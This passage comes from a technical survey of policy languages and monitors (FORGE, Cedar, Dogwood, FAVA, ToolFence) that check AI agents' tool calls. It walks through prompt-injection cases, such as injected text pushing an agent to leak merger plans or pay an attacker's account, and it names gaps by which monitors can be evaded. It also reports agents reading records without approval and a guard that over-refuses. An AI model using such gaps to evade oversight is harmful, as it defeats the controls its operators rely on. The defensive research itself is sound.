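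In FORGE, a missing fact can lead to a permission, a danger that DeTreville avoided in Binder. The word "not" doesn't reliably show where this happens. The push rules safely refuse if the record lacks a successful scan, but they permit the push if it lacks an edit. The rules about the vendor document contain no "not", yet the monitor would release the email if event v5 were missing. Because a denial overrides a permission, any new fact about taint can take a permission away, so the policy as a whole isn't monotonic.

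The agent can't exploit this by withholding information, because FORGE's own code writes the record. FORGE relies on that code to observe faithfully for the protection that Binder got from monotonicity. This is much more demanding than checking signatures, which is all Binder had to do.

### Tests with secrets, refunds and drug labels

Palumbo and colleagues tested information-flow rules on an agent based on GPT-4.1-mini, which had an email tool and files at four levels of secrecy. Injected text disguised as a system update instructed the agent to send top-secret merger plans to an outside "auditor". When the only safeguard was a written instruction not to leak data, the agent sent the plans in all five trials.

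With FORGE, the agent sent the plans in none of 15 trials. Five trials used rules like those for the vendor document. The other ten used the Bell-LaPadula policy, a classic design that forbids reading above one's clearance and writing to anyone below it. An agent with top-secret clearance read the plans but could not send them. An agent with the next lower clearance never found them, because the monitor refused its requests to list top-secret files. Under every policy, the agent still emailed an ordinary quarterly report to a colleague. The trials confirm that the mechanism works, but they used only one injected text and one small model, so they can't show how well FORGE would do against varied attacks.

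The customer-service test was much larger, with 3,936 trials. It used τ²-bench, in which a simulated customer asks an airline or a shop for bookings, changes and refunds. Three models attempted 164 tasks four times each, with and without FORGE. All the agents had the company's rules in writing. In the trials with FORGE, it also enforced a Datalog version with several dozen rules for each company, such as a ban on adding luggage the customer had not requested.

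| Successful trials | Airline, without FORGE | Airline, with FORGE | Retail, without FORGE | Retail, with FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 81.0% | 87.5% | 87.3% |
| Average | 74.7% | 81.5% | 86.3% | 87.4% |

Agents were more successful with FORGE as a guard because its refusals came with reasons, and agents often used these to correct themselves. They completed the task in 52 of the 68 airline trials and 108 of the 131 retail trials in which FORGE refused something. In the airline tasks where FORGE never intervened, the average success rate was the same with and without it.

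The benchmark mainly checks the final state of the company's database, so these percentages don't measure how well agents followed the rules. In 17 retail trials without FORGE, the agent looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, and 13 of those trials got full marks. FORGE also didn't enforce every rule in the written policies. Both policies allow only one tool call at a time, but nobody had translated this rule into Datalog. Agents broke it in about a third of the airline turns that used tools, with or without FORGE.

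The drug-safety test used MALADE, in which five agents based on GPT-4.1 work together to assess whether a type of drug affects a health outcome, for example whether beta blockers reduce deaths after a heart attack. One agent reads drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The policy allows this only if the user has the role `fda-access` and a supervisor has approved the access in the agent's current session.

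In 15 trials without FORGE, the agents read labels without approval 40 times. With FORGE they never did, and all 15 answers were correct in both conditions. FORGE blocked 40 calls because each new session needs a new approval. The refusal message included an instruction to keep requesting approval until it succeeded, so the approval was a formality. The test still shows that FORGE can enforce the order and scope of approvals across agents.

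### Where the account number came from

Taint tracking is coarse for an agent that has to read email. A model's reply depends on the whole conversation, so everything the agent does after reading one outside message counts as tainted. A policy in FIDES, an earlier system, blocks every consequential action from that point on, which would stop Alice's assistant from paying any bill.

For AgentDojo, the benchmark from the AgentCap tests, Palumbo and colleagues wrote rules that look at the individual arguments of a call:

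```
deny(A)     :- sink(A), tainted(A), destination(A, V), not anchored(V).
anchored(V) :- user_request(Q), contains_identifier(Q, V).
anchored(V) :- known_destination(V).
```

A sink is an action that sends something out, such as a payment. Its destination is anchored if it appears in the user's own request, a list the operator maintains, or certain other trusted sources. Alice's assistant could pay PowerCo, which is on the operator's list, even after reading the attacker's email, but it couldn't pay Account66. The same rule would also block payment to a genuine new supplier whose account number appears only on an emailed invoice.

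Other rules allow an action only if the user asked for that kind of effect, such as a deletion, and the specific target is authorized. The target is harder to check when the user describes it indirectly. If Alice asks an agent to delete her largest file, the agent gets the file's name from a listing of all her files. The policy therefore computes which listed file is largest and compares the result with the agent's choice.

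If a deletion only had to match one listing, the agent could delete the largest file, request a new listing, and then delete the second-largest file, which would now be listed as the largest. A further rule prevents this by refusing the deletion if any listing in the agent's history shows a different file as the largest. If a larger file arrives between two listings, this rule also stops the agent from deleting either the old largest file or the new one.

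The test used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, with 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacked runs, each repeated five times. In the results below, one of the benchmark's built-in defenses also reminded the agent of the user's request after every batch of tool results.

| Defense added to the reminder | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
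| none | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% | 5.93 s |
| a model selects the permitted tools in advance | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 6.40 s |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% | 10.18 s |
| FORGE with the argument rules | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% | 7.70 s |

Checking arguments instead of the whole conversation nearly doubled the number of completed tasks, with about the same security. But the agent still completed only 62.5% of harmless tasks, compared with 83.7% with the reminder alone. Selecting tools in advance is far simpler and lowered the completion rate by only half as much, so it may be the better choice where an occasional successful attack does little damage. GPT-5.4's completion rate fell far less with AgentCap, but the models and rules differ too much to rank the two designs.

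The 0.9% figure overstates the harm because the benchmark counts some attacks as successful even when FORGE blocked every call they needed. Excluding those leaves 10 of 4,745 runs, or 0.2%. In all ten, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which never reaches the monitor because it involves no tool call.

Without the reminder, three attacks also got past the argument rules. They asked for the most expensive hotel in Paris on the dates the user had given. The hotel was in a trusted catalogue, so its name had an acceptable origin. The user had wanted the best-rated hotel below a certain price, but no rule checked this. Palumbo and colleagues used the benchmark's standard attack texts, so the results don't show how well FORGE would stop an attacker who knew its rules and looked for such gaps.

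The decisions themselves are fast. With 32 agents running at once, the median decision time was 0.19 milliseconds measured at the monitor and 0.72 milliseconds measured at the agent. Most of the delay comes from agents retrying after a refusal. On AgentDojo, the argument rules raised the median running time by about 6%, but the mean by 30%. In the test with secret files, the taint rules doubled the mean, from 5.3 to 11.1 seconds.

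An operator also has to set the policy before the task begins, because FORGE doesn't adapt it to each request. FORGE's Datalog has no built-in concept of time, so a limit such as "three payments an hour" requires rules that compare timestamps. Palumbo and colleagues suggest adding operators from temporal logic, which describes how events follow one another.

### Cedar in Amazon's gateway

Rules about the order of events are common in practice. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined developers' instruction files for coding agents in public GitHub repositories and found rules such as not committing code before running the tests in 90% of the projects.

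Amazon's cloud division, AWS, started from a language that can't express such rules. Its AgentCore gateway stands between agents and their tools, and refuses every call unless a Cedar policy permits it. The feature left its trial phase in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A simplified example from AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* lets an agent give a discount on large orders:

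```
permit (principal, action == Action::"discount", resource)
when   { context.input.quantity >= 50 && principal.tier == "Platinum" }
unless { context.input.products.contains("limited_edition") };
```

The customer's tier comes from a login token, which the model can't alter, but the agent supplies the quantity and product types in its call. The gateway can reject forbidden values but can't detect false ones, so an agent that left `limited_edition` off the list would get the discount unless the shop's software checked the order again.

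The gateway also hides tools from the agent if the policy would always refuse them. Cedar's analyzer can catch policy changes that are easy to misread. Suppose an administrator adds a condition limiting the exception above to orders of more than 200 items. The analysis shows that this seemingly stricter policy is more permissive than the original, because an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount.

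Cedar gives the same request the same answer, whatever happened before. It could forbid all email to outsiders, or permit only certain addresses, but it can't distinguish the agent's attempt to leak the internal file from a harmless message to the same person. An application could work out whether a message is tainted and pass the result to Cedar with the request. The hardest part of the policy would then be in the application's code, which Cedar's analysis doesn't cover.

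### Dogwood: conditions on the past

In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an open-source extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier tool calls and their results. It is based on a form of temporal logic, the same kind of extension that Palumbo and colleagues suggested for FORGE. Every Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. Here is an example from AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, slightly shortened:

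```
permit (principal, action == Action::"transfer_funds", resource)
when temporal {
    formerly within 1h Action::"get_account_balance"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        output.accountId: context.input.toAccount }
};
```

The agent may transfer money only to an account that appeared in a lookup result during the past hour. This rule blocks transfers to an account number the model invented. It gives less protection against prompt injection, because an attacker who is also a customer could tell the agent to look up the attacker's account first. FORGE's rules check whether the user named the account. Dogwood's rules can't check this because its history contains tool calls but not the user's messages.

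The operator `since` can make an approval valid for only one transfer. The condition holds if an approval exists and no transfer has been completed since. DynPAL would do this with a rule that changes a stored fact, while Dogwood checks the history. Other operators count events or add up amounts, so Dogwood can stop the billing agent from paying the same 150 euros ten times. SecPAL's delegations could not prevent this.

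A limit on a total amount is easy to get wrong when an agent makes several calls at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an example with a $5,000 limit, where three transfers of $2,000 are requested before any of them is complete. A policy that adds up completed transfers permits all three, because the total is still zero at each check. Changing one word in the policy, from `response` to `request`, makes it add up requested transfers instead, so it refuses the third.

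Dogwood's history covers only one session, and AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the caller chooses the session's identifier. A caller who starts a new session starts a new count, so AWS warns against relying on these limits to stop a determined caller. Much as with missing events in FORGE, the effect of an empty history depends on the kind of rule. It leads to a refusal if the rule permits a transfer only after an approval, but it lets an email through if the rule forbids email after the agent has read a confidential file. Trusted code outside the agent therefore has to choose the identifier. Changing a temporal policy also ends all open sessions and resets their running totals.

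The table compares how the three languages handle some policies for Alice's agents.

| Policy | Cedar | Dogwood | FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| no single payment above 200 euros | yes | yes | yes |
| no more than 500 euros in 24 hours | no | yes, within one session | yes, by comparing timestamps |
| no email to outsiders that untrusted text and a secret may both have influenced | no | only by the order of events in a session | yes |
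| payments only to recipients the user named | no | no | yes |
| proof that a new version permits nothing extra | yes | not with temporal conditions | not in general |

For a single agent, tracking order often gives the same result as tracking influence, because everything the model has read may affect what it does next. The results differ when several agents work together. If the agents share a session, Dogwood would block one agent's email because of a secret that only another agent had read. If they have separate sessions, it would miss a secret that one agent passed to another in a message. FORGE can follow such a message through any number of agents if its code recorded every step.

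The last row is the reason Dogwood is a separate language. Its designers kept temporal conditions out of Cedar because policies that use them lose Cedar's formal analysis. According to InfoQ, evaluation can also take longer as the history grows. AWS limits its own service to 25 temporal policies per engine, three temporal operators per policy, and a window of at most 24 hours. The public reference interpreter is only for trying out the language. Anyone who builds a production system must also protect the history, since a false or missing event can change a decision.

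### FAVA: a constraint solver before every action

FAVA runs a solver before each action that has an effect, whereas Cedar's analyzer runs its solver before deployment. A language model first turns the task and its rules into a structured list of files, actions, duties and destinations, and an ordinary program converts the list into a graph. During the task, FAVA adds each new event to the graph.

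In the formulas, H[v, ℓ] means that event v carries the label ℓ, such as "secret", and A[v, c] means that v receives the capability c, such as sending data over the network. These are a ban and a duty in that form:

∀v. ¬(H[v, secret] ∧ A[v, net:send])

A[v, commit] ⇒ Seen(tests_passed, v)

The ban would stop the leak in the vendor example. The label "secret" passes along the edge from v5 to v6, so H[v6, secret] is true, but sending the email requires A[v6, net:send] to be true. No assignment can satisfy both the ban and the request, and the solver returns the path from v5 to v6 as a counterexample. The duty lets the agent commit code only if an earlier event has established that the tests passed.

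Each event inherits the labels of the events before it, so FAVA can follow chains of any length without recursive Datalog. A Datalog engine would derive the same labels, but the solver can also choose among an action's optional capabilities to grant as few as possible. A policy can name trusted functions that remove a label, such as one that redacts secrets in a text. A model's own summary doesn't count as a trusted function. FAVA treats a shell command as a single action, so it can't trace data through the programs that the command starts.

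Zhang and colleagues prove that the solver never approves a flow that the policy forbids, as long as the graph is correct. They tested the whole system on 801 cases, and report that 90.5% of its decisions were right. The results look different when harmless cases are counted separately:

| Test set | Violations blocked | Harmless cases allowed |
|---|---|---|
| OctoBench | 196 of 201 | 1 of 16 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 301 of 303 | 2 of 56 |
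| ActPlane, public cases | 20 of 20 | 15 of 15 |
| ActPlane, recorded traces | 114 of 114 | 76 of 76 |

A guard that refused everything would have been right in 92.6% of the OctoBench cases, compared with 90.8% for FAVA, and would have tied with FAVA on OpenAgentSafety. One cause is that FAVA refuses any task the language model still classifies as sensitive or ambiguous, even when the solver has found no violation. FAVA made no mistakes on the ActPlane sets, where the cases came with structured or labeled evidence and the model had much less to interpret.

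## Who writes the rules for agents, 2025 to 2026

Some of FAVA's wrong decisions came from the language model that interpreted the task, even though the solver worked correctly. Any guard with formal rules depends on a similar step, because someone has to translate an organization's English requirements into those rules. The grid studies found this slow and error-prone even for people who knew computers well. A language model can now do it in seconds, but recent studies suggest that even the best models, which rarely get the syntax wrong, often write a valid policy that permits something the person requesting it didn't intend.

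### Before deployment or for each task

An expert can still write the rules by hand, but this takes time. Hong and colleagues hand-coded 23 of the 88 rules in an English policy for an agent that handles medical records. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), Mondl, Maisel and Brock gave the same policy to a language model, which wrote Cedar rules for more of it than Hong and colleagues had coded. Cedar's tools checked each draft for syntax errors, contradictions and rules with no effect. Another model judged whether the draft matched the English, and the first model revised it.

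Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded agent runs against the finished policy. On ordinary tasks with the benchmark's standard tools, the policy blocked all 89 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. They attribute their high block rates to better coverage of the English policy. This may be right, since two of the rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before changing a record. But a guard that refused every change would have blocked the same 89 runs, so the result doesn't show that the rules are correct.

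FORGE and Amazon's AgentCore also let a model translate a written policy into rules before deployment. Palumbo and colleagues warn that the translation has no formal guarantee. The model may omit a clause, misstate a condition or add a rule nobody asked for. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the service drafts Cedar from plain English and checks the draft against the tool descriptions. It then uses automated reasoning to check for policies that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy.

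Conseca (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) has a model write a new policy for each task while the system runs. A program can enforce such a policy exactly, but Palumbo and colleagues object that nothing guarantees the policy matches what the user wanted. FORGE uses a fixed policy, which keeps the model out of enforcement.

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, also generate permissions for each task. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to pay PowerCo 150 euros. Before the assistant reads any email, a separate model receives only her request and trusted descriptions of the tools. In simplified form, it produces this permission:

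```
tool:       pay
recipient:  PowerCo    (from Alice's request)
amount:     150        (from Alice's request)
uses:       1
```

An ordinary program checks every call against the permission. It refuses a payment to Account66 because the recipient doesn't match, and a second payment to PowerCo because the assistant has already used the permission once. The attacker's email can't widen the permission because the model that wrote the permission never saw the email.

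If Alice asks the assistant to pay the account named on her latest bill, the permission must specify which tool and which field the account number has to come from. A forged bill that arrives through the same tool could meet that condition. If the first model misses a step that the task needs, another isolated model reviews the proposed call and can approve it, so what the agent may do again depends on a language model.

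On the AgentDojo benchmark with Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to 0%, while the completion rate for harmless tasks fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. On AgentLAB, where attacks unfold over many steps, 29.4% still succeeded, down from 76.3%. These figures don't measure whether the permissions matched the requests, so an overly broad permission would go unnoticed if no attack in the benchmark exploited it.

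### What coverage and faithfulness checks catch

Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking a translated policy for coverage, meaning that every relevant requirement has at least one rule, and for faithfulness, meaning that every rule has a source in the original text.

Suppose a company's policy lets the assistant pay listed suppliers but requires Alice's approval for payments above 200 euros. A translation that only permits payments to listed suppliers fails the coverage check because no rule represents the approval requirement. If it also permits refunds, it fails the faithfulness check. FORGE's customer-service test had this kind of coverage gap because nobody had translated the ban on simultaneous tool calls.

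Software can also search the rules for contradictions, such as a permission that a prohibition always cancels, and for rules that a more general one makes redundant. For recursive Datalog, this search can't always give a complete answer. It also can't detect a rule that is consistent with the others but differs from what its author intended. If the threshold for approval were 200 euros in the English sentence but 2,000 in the rule, someone would have to compare the two to notice the error.

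*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) makes checking rules against their source text part of translating a document into Cedar. It labels each sentence of the document. A model records which requests each sentence affects, then writes one short Cedar condition for each requirement. A reviewer, either a person or another model, sees the condition in plain English next to its source sentence and approves or rejects it.

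AutoCedar uses the approved conditions to calculate which requests the finished policy must allow and which it must refuse. A model then writes the policy, and Cedar's analyzer checks it against those limits. If the policy fails, the model usually receives a request that the policy decided wrongly and an instruction to tighten or loosen the rules. If two requirements conflict, AutoCedar finds the smallest set of conditions that can't all hold, so the reviewer doesn't have to search the whole document.

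Some mistakes are made in choosing the vocabulary, before anyone writes a condition. In a music app example, band members may download the tracks of their new album. A model could represent this by giving users the role "band member", but that would let a member of any band download the album. The correct version links each track to the members of its own band. Vatsa and colleagues point out that later checks can't detect the wrong choice because they all use the same vocabulary. RT's shared vocabularies had a similar weakness.

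### One sentence, two policies

Some sentences have more than one reasonable translation. Consider this rule for a finance department:

> Finance managers may issue payments only during business hours and only for approved invoices, unless they are on the company network.

The exception could apply only to the approval requirement, or to the business hours as well. Here are both readings in simplified Cedar:

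```
// Reading A: the network replaces only the approval
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { principal.financeManager && context.businessHours &&
       (resource.invoiceApproved || context.onNetwork) };

// Reading B: the network replaces both conditions
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { principal.financeManager &&
       ((context.businessHours && resource.invoiceApproved)
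        || context.onNetwork) };
```

The two policies agree on most requests by a finance manager:

| Time | Invoice | On the network | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | approved | no | allowed | allowed |
| 10:00 | not approved | yes | allowed | allowed |
| 22:00 | approved | no | refused | refused |
| 22:00 | approved | yes | refused | allowed |

Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, use a similar rule and treat reading B as a mistake. Their full specification makes the intended reading clear, but the short sentence alone doesn't. Both policies pass the coverage and faithfulness checks, and neither contains a contradiction. An engineer who has both versions can use Cedar's analyzer to find a request on which they differ, such as the one in the last row, and ask the finance department whether to allow it. If a model writes only one version, nothing prompts anyone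 to ask the department which reading it intended.

### How often models get it right

Zhou and colleagues gave models 375 written requirements, each with a list of the types, attributes and actions that the Cedar policy could use. To count as correct, a policy had to pass every check in a generated test plan. Vatsa and colleagues applied a stricter standard to 200 other cases, requiring each policy to permit exactly the same requests as a reference policy that a program had compiled separately. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) translated 372 statements into Rego. They counted a policy as correct if it compiled and passed both a style checker and generated tests.

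| Test | Method | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar, 375 requirements | GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 33.6% |
| | Claude Opus 5, one attempt | 30.7% |
| | Qwen3.5-9B, after special training | 46.9% |
| Cedar, 200 requirements | GPT-6-Luna, direct generation | 66.0% |
| | GPT-6-Luna with AutoCedar | 89.0% |
| Rego, 372 statements | Claude, one prompt | 15.3% |
| | Claude, step-by-step pipeline | 50.3% |

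The percentages aren't comparable across the three tests, which differ in difficulty as well as in what counts as correct.

In the first test, 97.9% of GPT-6 Astra's policies and all of Claude Opus 5's were valid Cedar, so almost all the failures were errors of meaning. The policies most often permitted too much. GPT-6 Astra failed 35.7% of the checks for excessive access and 20.3% of the checks for missing access. Claude Opus 5 failed 39.6% and 12.4%, respectively.

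Some of these failures may come from errors in the test, because AutoCedar generated the test's plans. Vatsa and colleagues compared AutoCedar's plans with the reference policies and found that 19 of 197 finished policies had passed their plans but were still wrong. In all 19 cases, the plan itself was wrong. If the first test had faulty plans at a similar rate, they would explain only a small part of its failures. But they make the trained model's lead less impressive. The same software produced the model's training data and its test, so the model may partly have learned how that software interprets ambiguous sentences, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.

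A fixed vocabulary made the task much easier. For a single fictional company with six actions, the small Qwen model solved 7.8% of new cases before training on 1,024 of the company's other cases and 94.9% afterward. This supports DeTreville's idea of giving each application a small vocabulary, although few companies have a thousand verified policies to train on.

Models are also much better at meeting a formal target than at working out what the target should be. AutoCedar's benchmark of 221 tasks supplies the limits on each policy in advance. GPT-5.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 both produced a passing policy for every task, in fewer than three attempts on average.

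In the Rego test, the single prompt produced no code at all for 295 of the 372 statements, which accounts for most of its low score. On the 77 statements that both methods translated, the single prompt was correct for 74.0% and the pipeline for 90.9%. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy also looked for particular mistakes in these 77 policies:

| Needed in the policy | Single prompt | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
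| an explicit prohibition | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| a condition on who owns the record | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| a condition on status, such as "pending" | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

The samples are tiny, but the mistakes are easy to understand. If a model drops the word "own" from "patients may read their own records", every patient can read every record. A model can also turn "the assigned nurse" into any nurse. A missing prohibition may do no harm at first, because the policy refuses by default, but the action goes through once someone adds a rule that permits it. The pipeline generated its tests from its own interpretation of each sentence, so a misreading at that stage could pass the tests.

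These three tests don't show how well models write recursive Datalog, such as FORGE's rules for tracing influence. Zhou and colleagues also left out requirements that depend on past actions the system doesn't store, although rules about the order of events are common for agents.

### Reading what a model wrote

If a model writes the policy and a solver checks it, there is much less reason to use a near-English syntax like SecPAL's. A model can handle awkward syntax, so language designers could choose whatever is easiest to analyze.

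But someone still has to approve the result, and a reviewer who didn't write the rule has to work out its intended meaning from the text. The mistakes above are also hard to see, because the policy is valid and looks reasonable. Vatsa and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than half of developers said they always check AI-generated code before releasing it.

A model could explain the policy in English, but the explanation can be wrong too. In *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (2026), a model described formal rules for business readers. In one set of three rules, it wrongly merged two that overlapped. Another model graded the explanations, so the test didn't measure whether a person would have noticed the mistake.

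*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) describes a stricter check, in which a model explains a policy and then rebuilds it from the explanation alone. Vatsa and colleagues report that the rebuilt policy was equivalent to the original 93.7% of the time with reasoning models and 45.8% of the time with other models. Equivalence shows that the explanation matches the original policy, but that policy may still not be what the organization wanted.

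AutoCedar's study of 14 readers comes closest to testing whether people notice a wrong rule. The readers saw a requirement, a request and excerpts from two unlabeled policies, and chose the policy that handled the request better. They preferred AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 answers and the directly generated one in 8. But a reviewer normally sees only one policy, with no second version to compare it with and no well-chosen request to show where it might fail. Neither this study nor the accuracy tests of Cedar and Rego tested whether people notice a wrong rule under those conditions.

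On balance, readability matters more when a model writes the rules, but people now need to read example requests as well as the rules themselves. A finance manager may not be able to check a Cedar policy, but can easily say whether a colleague on the company network should be able to make a payment at 22:00. A solver can find such questions by comparing different models' translations of the policy. It won't find a mistake that all the translations share, so someone who knows the policy's purpose should still read the rules that permit payments, deletions or disclosures.

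Per-task permissions leave little time to review each policy. ToolFence's designers wanted to avoid frequent approval prompts because users accept most of them, which suggests that few people would read a new policy for every request. Narrow permissions are therefore the better protection. A mistake in a permission for one 150-euro payment can cost Alice 150 euros, while a mistake in a standing policy affects every request until someone notices it.
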